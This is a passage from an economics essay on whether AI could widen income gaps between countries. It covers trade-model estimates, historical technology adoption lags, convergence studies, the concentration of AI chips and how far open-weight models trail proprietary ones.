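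Forethought also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. A company could avoid sales that spread its technology more easily than a country could, but it would start with far less physical capital. The world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. A company with $1 trillion of capital and nine months before rivals matched its AI would need machines that could double in number every month, which would bring its capital to $512 trillion. Forethought thinks this unlikely, and had estimated a doubling time of about a year soon after AI matches human abilities. It later judged faster doubling more plausible, because the company's AI might already be far beyond human abilities when the race began.

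### A trade model of the next decade

These scenarios involve machines that can run a whole economy. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) studies a nearer prospect, in which firms use AI to help with existing tasks. Its model covers 76 countries and 45 sectors, and uses 2019 data on which sectors buy from which, at home and abroad. As in Acemoglu and Ventura's model, buyers treat products from different countries as imperfect substitutes.

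The economists estimate each sector's productivity gain by multiplying the gain in tasks where AI helps (30%, from experiments), the share of such tasks in the sector, and the expected rise in the share of firms using AI for core work. For example, AI could help with 48% of tasks in finance by their narrower measure. If use among firms rose by 40 percentage points, productivity in finance would rise by 5.8% over a decade. The economists then use the model to calculate how prices, trade and incomes adjust.

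In the central scenario, where AI spreads about as fast as computers and the internet did, it adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in real income per person over ten years. Latin American countries such as Mexico and Colombia are at the low end, while the United States, Switzerland and Luxembourg are near the top. Over the decade, income per person in a country at the top would rise by about 9% relative to a country at the bottom. The range is 0.03 to 0.4 points with slower adoption and 0.2 to 1.2 points with faster adoption.

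Most of the difference between countries comes from adoption. If every country adopted AI as widely as the United States, the smallest national gain in labour productivity would rise from 0.1 to about 0.7 points a year. The adoption forecasts are uncertain, especially outside the rich countries. The statistical method predicts very little use in China and India, whereas several surveys find about 50% more use there than in the United States. The economists mostly report the survey-based results, in which both countries have some of the larger gains.

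### Gains from other countries' AI

A country can benefit from AI that its own firms don't use, because foreign firms that do use it can sell their products more cheaply. In the central scenario, cheaper imports account for up to half of the total gain in several central and eastern European countries, and sometimes more than half in Latin America.

A country still can't rely on imports alone. In a scenario where every country except one adopts AI, the one left out loses sales to foreign competitors and has to accept lower prices for its exports. For the median OECD country, this cancels almost all of the benefit from cheaper imports, leaving a gain of only about 0.03 points a year. The United Kingdom and Israel would lose a lot of business because they specialise in finance and computer services, where AI raises productivity most. Norway and Australia would suffer because buyers can easily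 get the same commodities from other exporters. Here, too, trade helps a lagging country more when its products are hard to replace.

Filippucci and colleagues also let firms learn about AI from their foreign suppliers. A sector adopts AI faster if it buys many of its inputs from countries where more firms use AI, and the effect grows with the gap in adoption. When they set the strength of these spillovers to match evidence on how patenting spreads, incomes barely change. With spillovers about six times as strong, Mexico's gain triples because it buys so much from the United States. Gains rise by 40–90% in Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica, and by 30–40% in Greece and several countries in central and eastern Europe. The ranking of countries stays largely the same.

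The economists assumed the stronger spillover, choosing it so that adoption in Latin America would rise as much as in the European Union countries that gain least. They based their judgment of which tasks AI can help with on the language models available in 2023 and software built on them, and left out robots. AI has become far more capable since then, so the gains could be larger than they project.

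The model can't show whether growth rates would diverge permanently, because it compares the world economy before and after a single rise in productivity, and people in it don't decide how much to save or how much research to do. The economists multiply the initial income gains by 1.5 to allow for the extra capital that countries accumulate as they get richer. This is the long-run effect when capital receives a third of income. By the same reasoning, the multiplier would be 20 if capital received 95% of income, and there would be no finite multiplier if machines could do everything without running short of land or materials.

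## How fast technologies have spread between countries

How far a country falls behind an accelerating frontier depends on its adoption lag D or its catch-up rate σ. Economists have estimated adoption lags from two centuries of records on particular technologies. They have also studied how quickly poor countries catch up in productivity and income, but those results are harder to convert into D or σ.

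### Late arrival and low use

A country can trail the frontier because a technology arrived late or because people use little of it after it arrives. Comparing usage alone does not separate these causes. For example, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) report in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a study for the World Intellectual Property Organization, that Vietnam had as many personal computers per person in 1994 as the United States had in 1980. Either late arrival or low use could produce that 14-year gap.

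Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, separate the effects of late arrival and low use with records of 25 technologies in 139 countries, from spinning machines in 1779 to the internet. They build on a pattern that Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn identified in 2010. If you plot the logarithm of a technology's use, relative to the size of the economy, against time, the curves for different countries have similar shapes. Some lie further to the right because the technology arrived later, and some lie lower because the country uses less of it than its income would suggest, which Comin and Mestieri call a lower intensity of use.

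The bend in the curve of a technology's use helps separate when it arrived in a country from how intensively the country uses it. Use climbs steeply at first and then flattens towards a straight line. In the equation, the bend comes from the logarithm of the number of years since arrival, so the growth from this term is four times as fast five years after arrival as after twenty. The sharpness of the bend therefore indicates the arrival date, even if a country's records start a little later. Once the curve is nearly straight, the arrival date hardly affects it, and any remaining difference in height reflects intensity.

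The method assumes that the curve for a given technology bends the same way in every country. When Comin and Mestieri let the bend vary, they could not reject a common shape in 94% of cases. A more practical problem is that many countries' records begin after the bend. After dropping implausible and imprecise estimates, they kept 1,189 of 1,841 pairs of countries and technologies.

### How long technologies took to arrive

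The average lag in these estimates is 42 years, measured from a technology's invention, so it includes the years that even the leading countries took to start using it. Since D is the delay behind the frontier country, the difference between early and late adopters is a closer measure of D.

The table gives lags in years for some of the technologies. "Early" and "late" refer to the 10th and 90th percentiles of the countries with usable estimates. The figures for solar power, electric cars and 4G come from Fink and colleagues. They extended the method to 31 technologies and found a similar average lag of 41 years.

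| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag | Early adopters | Late adopters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 21 | 180 | 159 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 4 | 92 | 88 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 16 | 71 | 55 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 6 | 65 | 59 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 39 | 65 | 26 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 11 | 17 | 6 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 36 | 38 | 2 |
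| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | −1 | 4 | 5 |

(The negative lag for 4G is an estimation error.)

Electric cars show why the starting point matters. They took 37 years to spread after General Motors built a prototype in 1973, but then reached early and late adopters within about two years of each other, so every country shared nearly all of the lag. The estimate for electric cars covers only 21 countries, and the one for the internet only 42.

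Late adopters of the telephone, electricity and cars were about 55 to 90 years behind early adopters. For personal computers and the internet, the gap was about six years. A country's D also varies from one technology to another. Fink and colleagues find that differences between technologies by themselves account for 58% of the variation in lags, while differences between countries account for 28%.

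### Rough values for D and σ

Comin and Mestieri also fitted separate trends for 17 Western countries, a group that includes Japan, and for the rest of the world. Subtracting the Western lag from the non-Western one gives an estimate of D that uses all the technologies. Under linear catch-up, a country has the same relative productivity as it would with a fixed lag of D years if

σ = g / (e^(gD) − 1)

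The table applies this formula with frontier growth of 2% a year.

| Year of invention | Western lag | Non-Western lag | D | Equivalent σ | Non-Western intensity of use, relative to the West |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 42 years | 1.5% | 55% |
| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 14 years | 6% | 37% |
| 1950 | 14 years | 20 years | 6 years | 15% | 29% |
| 1983 | 11 years | 14 years | 3 years | 28% | 24% |

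Howitt's σ of 3.6% fits technologies from the middle of the nineteenth century. The most recent values are the least certain. In the data of Fink and colleagues, the trends for advanced and developing economies meet around 1980, which would make D zero and σ infinite. For technologies invented after 1990, they find that lags have fallen faster in advanced economies than in developing ones, but they have only 12 observations for the advanced economies. For recent digital technologies, a D of three to six years seems reasonable.

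These lags come from the use of the technologies themselves, so they are better evidence than the lags Eaton and Kortum inferred from patents. But they come from a period when the frontier grew at about 2% a year, so they can't show whether D or σ would stay constant if the frontier grew much faster. At 2% growth, a lag D of six years and a σ of 15.7% both give a relative productivity of 0.89. At 18% growth, the same lag gives 0.34 and the same σ gives 0.47.

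When growth is that fast, even six years is a long delay, more than twice the 2.5-year limit for keeping the income ratio below 1.5 in Latham-Proença's central case.

### Technologies that arrive but see little use

The gap in intensity grew as the lags shrank. Comin and Mestieri put the average non-Western intensity at 47% of the Western level, but that average appears to include the Western countries. Without them, it would be about 36%. The trend in the table falls from 55% for a technology invented in 1820 to 24% for one invented in 1983.

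Comin and Mestieri put the estimated lags and intensities into a growth model to see how much they affect income. Western income per person rose from 1.9 times the non-Western level in 1820 to 7.2 times in 2000, so the ratio grew almost fourfold. In the model, it grows 2.95-fold, about three quarters as much.

Adoption lags and intensity of use each account for half of the modelled divergence in the nineteenth century, when industrial technologies reached non-Western countries decades late. In the twentieth century, shrinking lags helped those countries catch up. If intensity had stayed at its pre-industrial level, the income ratio between Western and non-Western countries would have been almost the same in 2000 as in 1820. The ratio would have grown 3.5-fold if only intensity had changed and the lags had stayed constant.

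The simulation shows that low use could account for the twentieth-century divergence, but it doesn't show what caused the low use. Comin and Mestieri checked whether newer technologies need more capital or produce goods that are harder to trade, and found no such pattern. Geography hasn't changed, and they note that the quality of institutions has converged, so neither is an obvious cause. They leave the question open.

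### Why low use is not a delay

In Comin and Mestieri's model, a shorter lag and a higher intensity both raise a country's long-run income relative to the frontier without changing its long-run growth rate. We can write the combined effect as

a = m e^(−gD)

where m is the effect of intensity. Their parameters turn an intensity of 24% into an m of about 0.13, because income falls more than in proportion to intensity. Other things equal, a country with that m and no lag would have an income 7.5 times lower than the frontier's.

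Low use reduces the level a country eventually reaches, however long it waits. At 2% growth, an adoption lag of 101 years would produce the same ratio of 7.5. If frontier growth rose to 18%, the ratio would still be 7.5 with a constant m, but a lag of 101 years would eventually make the frontier about 80 million times as rich. Converting low use into years therefore greatly exaggerates the effect of faster growth. For the same reason, it would be wrong to treat m as a low σ.

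This holds only if m is constant. If each new generation of technology were used less intensively than the one before, growth rates would diverge even with no adoption lag. In the historical data, non-Western countries' intensity of use was about 0.5% lower for each later year of invention. In the model, this trend lowers annual income growth by about 0.7 percentage points once its effect has fully reached output.

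Comin and Mestieri assume in their simulation that lags and intensities stay constant for technologies invented after 1983, and growth rates then become approximately equal by 2100. If the decline in intensity had continued, the gap would have kept widening. Their results are therefore consistent with a shared long-run growth rate but are not evidence for one.

Fink and colleagues find signs that the decline has ended. By their estimates, developing economies use 2G mobile networks at 110% of the intensity of advanced economies, 3G at 98% and 4G at 135%. But the mobile figures measure how many people live within range of a network, whether or not they own a phone. For personal computers, which are measured by the number of machines, average intensity is still about half the advanced level. The mobile figures are good evidence that infrastructure can now reach most people in poorer countries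 quickly, but weak evidence that people there use it as productively as people in advanced economies do.

### How long countries stay unproductive

If low use is a large part of the problem, productivity should catch up more slowly than the stock of machines or schooling. Imam and Temple's results fit this pattern. On average, countries remain in the lowest group for 44 years when ranked by productivity, 32 years by human capital and 16 years by capital. Imam and Temple calculated these averages from 1,097 five-year transitions between 1960 and 2015, with group boundaries defined relative to the United States and fixed at their 1975 values. A country in the lowest productivity group, with less than 65% of the American level, has an 11.4% chance of leaving it within five years.

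Countries also move down. Over five years, a country in the second-lowest productivity group has a 19% chance of falling into the lowest and a 17% chance of moving up. In the catch-up equation, a country with constant σ and g always moves towards its steady state, so it crosses any given boundary at most once. How long a country stays in a group also depends on where the boundary is. If the lowest group contains only countries below 20% of American productivity, the average stay there is about 8 years. We therefore can't convert these figures into a value of σ, although they show that productivity is slow to change.

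Imam and Temple then split the observations at the median level of human capital in each year. The average stay in the lowest productivity group is 79 years in the half with less human capital and 28 years in the other half. Randomly reshuffling the countries would very rarely produce such a large difference between the two halves' movements between productivity groups. Including human capital also improves predictions for countries left out of the estimation.

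They nevertheless reject the conclusion that schooling causes the faster exit. Countries with more human capital tend to start closer to the boundary. Among countries in the lowest group, controlling for exact initial productivity cuts the estimated effect of human capital on the chance of leaving by almost two thirds, and controlling for income as well cuts it to nearly zero. Countries with more human capital also tend to have better management, finance, infrastructure and government, any of which could explain the faster exit.

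The relationship doesn't depend entirely on the boundary, however. Among countries with similar productivity, income and capital, those whose human capital is higher by a fifth of the American level gain on the United States in productivity by about 0.8 percentage points more a year. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with σ being higher where people have more skills. The data don't support a precise threshold like Benhabib and Spiegel's, because the best-fitting cutoff, 68% of American human capital, has a 95% range from 40% to 84%.

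Wider access to technology has not visibly shortened the time countries spend in the lowest productivity group. The average stay was 38 years before 1995 and 56 years afterwards, but the difference is not statistically significant. The estimates also depend on the period used to measure movement. Using ten-year transitions lowers the average stay over the whole sample from 44 years to 30.

### Whether poor countries have been catching up in income

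*The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* (Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian, 2021) reports that incomes have on average grown faster in poorer countries than in richer ones since the mid-1990s. American income per person was 17 times India's in 1950 and nearly 30 times in 1990, but 9 times in 2017.

Economists measure income convergence by comparing countries' growth rates with the logarithm of their initial incomes. In *Converging to Convergence*, Kremer, Willis and You (2021) find that incomes diverged at 0.5% a year between 1985 and 1995 and converged at 0.7% a year between 2005 and 2015. At the second rate, a country with a tenth of another's income would grow about 1.6 percentage points faster. Patel and colleagues estimate a lower convergence rate of 0.425% a year for 124 countries between 2000 and 2019. At that rate, the average developing country would take about 170 years to close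 half its income gap.

In both studies, growth rose in poor countries and fell in rich ones, though Patel and colleagues give more weight to the rise. The share of low-income countries with negative average growth fell from 42% in the 1980s to 16% in the 2000s and 2010s. Middle-income countries have grown fastest, which helps reconcile average convergence with Imam and Temple's finding that countries rarely leave the lowest income group.

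Some economists read the same history differently. Johnson and Papageorgiou, who measure growth from a fixed starting date of 1960, find no convergence over the whole period. Daron Acemoglu and Carlos Molina object that each country may be heading for its own steady state. When they allow for this, they find that countries approach their steady states at 10% a year or more throughout the period, with no trend towards faster convergence. Kremer and colleagues reply that this method sets aside the differences between countries that they want to explain. When they let the estimated steady states change from decade to decade, they find that the steady states have also moved closer together since 1990.

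There is strong evidence that poor countries grew faster in the two decades before 2019, since the finding holds in several data sets and for different groups of countries. It is much less clear whether the change will last. Kremer and colleagues accept that it could be temporary, caused for example by high commodity prices, though the trend remains when they leave out countries that depend on natural resources.

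Verma (2024), in *Revisiting Global Income Convergence in the 21st Century*, uses incomes in 1980 as the baseline and finds convergence of 0.8% a year between 2000 and 2019 across 131 countries, and 1.5% outside sub-Saharan Africa. Outside that region, the ratio of income per person at the 90th percentile of countries to that at the 10th fell from 17 to 10. Verma attributes just over half of this narrowing to physical and human capital and 44% to productivity. Productivity's contribution rises to 65% if he assumes that capital receives a third of income in every country, instead of using each country's measured share.

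Much of the convergence in income may therefore have come from investment and schooling, and less from technology than the headline rates suggest. The rates also can't be values of σ, because a country in the catch-up equation approaches its steady state at a rate of σ+g. With frontier growth of 2%, even Verma's higher rate of 1.5% would imply a σ of −0.5%, which is impossible in the model. The rates are so low because the regressions compare countries heading for different steady states.

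## Where AI research capacity sits and how fast its results spread

Personal computers and the internet reached late-adopting countries about six years after early ones. AI can spread faster, because a company can sell online access to a model from the day the model launches. But a country that wants to automate research also needs chips to run the models, and most of those chips are in the United States.

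### Where the chips are

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing capacity added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI, a research group, bases these shares on customs records and estimates of China's own chip production. A Taiwanese news article about the estimates, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), reports that the American share of new capacity reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but they are weaker on average, partly because of American export controls.

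The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) puts the American share of AI computing capacity at about 74% in May 2025. This figure also comes from Epoch AI, but it is based on a list of known clusters that covers only 10–20% of the world total. Customs records give a similar share, so the true figure is probably close to three quarters.

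China's share is less certain. Epoch AI's count from the list of clusters puts it at 15%, but the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese data as a lower bound because outsiders know little about the country's computing infrastructure. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's capacity.

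World computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). If American capacity grew at that rate and is now about seven times China's, China has roughly what the United States had 20 months ago. The gap in chips may widen. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. Without access to foreign memory chips, Huawei's output could be around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028.

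Private investment is even more concentrated. The Council of Economic Advisers reports $109 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2024 and $9 billion in China, which came second. The website *US vs China*, quoting Stanford's figures, gives $285.9 billion and $12.4 billion for 2025, a ratio of 23. These figures leave out most government money. Adding China's estimated $56 billion of public AI spending in 2025 to the Chinese total would cut the ratio to about 4.

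The United States and China together account for nearly all the computation used to train frontier models, according to a chart by Poleg based on Epoch AI's database. Smaller models come from more countries. In 2024, American developers accounted for 154 of the 331 AI systems trained with roughly the computation of GPT-3, a 2020 model, or more.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies often build data centres abroad, so some of this capacity is outside the United States.

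The largest owners of AI chips rent out much of their computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the capacity they use to train and run models, so two of the companies closest to automating AI research rely on other companies' capital. Epoch AI also finds that most of the world's AI computing capacity probably doesn't go to the leading AI developers. A country's share of chips is a guide to how much research it could automate, but it may automate much less.

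Countries with few AI chips can get around the shortage by renting chips abroad. The American government has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022 (Tavenner 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*). But Chinese customers can generally rent chips located in other countries if they and their intended use pass certain checks, according to Epoch AI.

A data centre's location, ownership and use have different consequences in a growth model. Suppose an American cloud company owns a data centre in Norway and rents it to an AI developer in California. The income from the chips goes mainly to the cloud company's shareholders. The developer gets the discoveries and decides whether to publish them. Norway can tax and regulate the data centre, but it gains no knowledge from the research unless the developer shares the results.

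Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, compare where companies are headquartered with where production takes place across 47 countries and territories. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while four are located in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov add that neither headquarters nor production within a country is enough to give its government control.

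Cheap electricity doesn't necessarily attract chips. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) models trade in computing services between 85 countries. Hardware makes up most of the cost and sells at world prices, so total costs differ between countries by only 12–20%. Small obstacles in regulation, finance or buyers' trust are enough to cancel the savings from cheap power. The countries that most need outside capital are often weak in these areas, so the market alone may not spread research capacity much more widely.

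### How far other models trail the best ones

Models spread faster than the chips. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model for anyone to download, so a company or university with enough chips can run it without permission. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag by finding when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

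Kimi's lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. A lag calculated this way grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model, so the choice of comparison date can change it by a month or more.

Other estimates vary with what the test measures. Open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026 on Epoch AI's index, and Epoch AI had put the lag at about three months in October 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds a lag of 4.4 months in the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives six to seven months for hacking skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives about seven months for reasoning about pictures of furniture assembly.

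*How far behind are open models?* finds that, across 17 benchmarks, open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones. Developers can train on public questions, even by accident, so I think the longer lag is the better measure of general ability.

Even a ten-month lag is half the lag in chips. Chinese developers evidently get closer to the frontier in models than their share of computing capacity would suggest, so much of the relevant knowledge reaches them. In the equation AI labour = S × H × K, open weights spread the software, S, within months, but they do not increase K, the spending on computing capital. With identical software, a country with 72% of the world's capacity could still run about seven times as many virtual researchers as a country with 10%.

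### What a model lag leaves out

All these comparisons start from the date a proprietary model went on sale. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a developer uses each new model internally for four months before launch, an open-weight model three months behind the public frontier is seven months behind the model the developer's own researchers use. The longer lag is the relevant one for a race in automated research, but outsiders can't measure it.

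Publishing a model's weights also doesn't reveal how to make the next one. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Keller draws a similar distinction between using a foreign machine and understanding it well enough to invent something new. Unlike most imported machines, though, an open-weight model can do research for whoever runs it.

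Even if the lag between open and closed models stays constant, the gap in capability widens when progress speeds up. Mozilla estimates that the length of task the best closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so with a lag of 4.4 months they can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open models can. If that length doubled every 2.75 months, the same lag would mean tasks three times as long. Mozilla also finds that open models have recently been improving faster than closed ones, which would close the gap in about 11 months if that continued. However, the lag on Epoch AI's index has risen from three to four months, which is a reason to doubt that the gap will close.

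The newsletter Interconnects argues that closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, while open models sharply cut the cost of a task once they can do it. If so, a follower a few months behind could use AI cheaply for most ordinary work, but would regularly be late to discoveries that only the newest models can make.

### Secrecy and government controls

Romer's model assumes that all researchers have free access to existing knowledge. AI companies don't share their most useful methods freely. Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's November 2026 assessment, saying the evidence could speed up other developers. Anthropic has commercial motives for saying this, but if it is right, rivals lack knowledge that would help them, and they are further behind in research methods than in models.

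Governments can withhold models too. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

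The withdrawal lasted only 19 days, so it had little effect on anyone's long-run adoption lag, but it showed that a government can cut off access to a proprietary model almost at once. Davidson's view that blocking diffusion would take a large, coordinated effort is about stopping a technology from spreading for years, which is much harder than withdrawing a product for three weeks.

Open weights limit the damage from such an order. A country that loses access to the best proprietary model can fall back on an open one that is three to ten months older, if it has the chips, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. This protection lasts only while some developer near the frontier keeps publishing its weights. It may also weaken if open-weight developers train on the answers of proprietary models, because they can't do that with a model its owner never releases.

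### Falling costs

An AI model has not spread far if only rich companies can afford to run it. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a steeper fall than the average.

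At that pace, the ten-year adoption lag in Latham-Proença's example of a tenfold cost disadvantage would shrink to about 11 months (ln 10 / ln 13 ≈ 0.9 years). Epoch AI also found in August 2025 that AI models that fit on a consumer graphics card had matched earlier frontier models within a year.

The 11 months apply only to tasks where running the model is the main cost. A hospital adopting AI for diagnosis must also pay for equipment, reliable power, staff training and digital records, and none of these gets 13 times cheaper each year. Once the model is nearly free, these other costs determine when adoption is worth the money.

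### Who uses AI

AI use is spread much more widely than chips. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026). The Council of Economic Advisers cites data showing that the United States accounts for only 19% of ChatGPT's web traffic and that Israel and Singapore use Claude most per person. Middle-income countries accounted for half of the world's use of generative AI in 2024, more than their share of the world economy. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1%, partly because of a lack of electricity.

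AI has reached consumers unusually fast. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* fitted a trend to the spread of earlier household technologies in the United States. On that trend, ChatGPT would have taken about eight years to reach 10% of the population, but it took just under two. However, in April 2025 only about 5% of users paid for it, and most of the rest used models well below the frontier.

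Firms have been slower to build AI into their work, even in the leading country. The Council reports that 45% of American businesses in one set of payment data paid for AI subscriptions, but in a government survey from September 2025, only about 10% of firms used AI to produce goods and services. The payment data may overstate adoption, since they come from a company whose customers are probably quicker than most to try new technology. Using AI in production is also closer to adoption in a growth model than having a subscription is.

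Low use can mean either late arrival or the lower intensity of use that Comin and Mestieri found for earlier technologies. Generative AI's history is too short for economists to tell these apart, so none of these figures can be read as a lag in years.

### Discoveries made with AI

A published discovery can spread faster than the model that made it. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. The company published the proof on 26 October, according to its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude and supplied it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Lean's community certified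 it the next day, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Mathematicians in any country can now build on these results, even without access to the models. Published mathematics can therefore become available abroad about a week after its discovery. This is close to Jones's common stock of ideas, but mathematics is a favourable case because a proof needs no factory, a computer can check it, and a company gains prestige by publishing it. Better training methods or chip designs are worth more to a company when rivals don't have them, so published discoveries are not representative of everything AI finds.

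A company can also publish a result while keeping the means of producing it. At the end of November, Anthropic published four papers that an internal Claude model had produced on the security of encryption, as The Record reports in *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). Other researchers can use the papers but can't ask that model their own questions. In the two-country equations, the foreign stock of ideas grows for everyone, but only the leader has the additional research effort.

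Publication also doesn't guarantee that foreign researchers will use a result. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, examine about two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021. They compare the number of links between countries with the number expected if each country kept its total collaborations and citations but chose its partners at random. American and Chinese researchers collaborate with and cite each other less than expected, and the shortfall has grown since 2000, although the number of links has risen.

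France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel have moved closer to both countries, so ideas can still travel between the two through intermediaries. In Eaton and Kortum's network, such indirect links are enough to keep growth rates from diverging. The data stop before the current generation of AI, though, and citations miss much of what researchers learn from products, job changes and published code. The short lag of Chinese models suggests that ideas spread well through these other routes.

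### Which of these lags correspond to D

The lag of open-weight models corresponds to the adoption lag D only for AI software, and only for countries that can't buy the best proprietary model. For countries that can, the delay in access is close to zero. The 20-month lag in chips measures how far behind a country's research capital is, so it affects how many new ideas the country produces, but it is weak evidence of how soon the country can use ideas from abroad.

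The table shows how much each lag would matter if it made up all of D, using Latham-Proença's 16-point boost to growth and a much faster frontier that grows 100% a year.

| Lag | Income ratio with a 16-point boost | Productivity ratio with 100% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (best open-weight model) | 1.04 | 1.3 |
| 9 months (open models on private tests) | 1.13 | 2.1 |
| 6 years (arrival of personal computers and the internet) | 2.6 | 400 |

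After downloading a good model, firms still have to reorganise and buy equipment before they become more productive. If firms everywhere could skip these steps, even very fast growth at the frontier would cause little divergence. The steps add to D when they take longer in one country than in another. If they take five years in every country, they delay growth everywhere without adding to D.

History suggests that these steps are slow. The Council of Economic Advisers notes that much of the productivity growth of the 1990s came from technology firms had invested in during the 1970s and 1980s. Productivity statistics for 2026 therefore can't show how much AI will eventually raise output in any country, let alone how the effect will differ between countries.

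Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Growth in Advanced and Emerging Economies*, use data on 16 industries in 56 economies and conclude that generative AI is likely to help advanced economies more in the short run, because those economies do more cognitive work and are better prepared to use AI. Both differences affect how much a country can do with AI once it has access, so a shorter lag in access to models would not remove them.

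To measure D directly, economists would compare the dates when firms in different countries reached the same level of productive use, as they have done for electricity and the telephone. Researchers would have to survey firms about which tasks AI performs and how much it changes output, because counts of users or downloads don't show whether a factory runs on AI or just has a few employees who use a chatbot.
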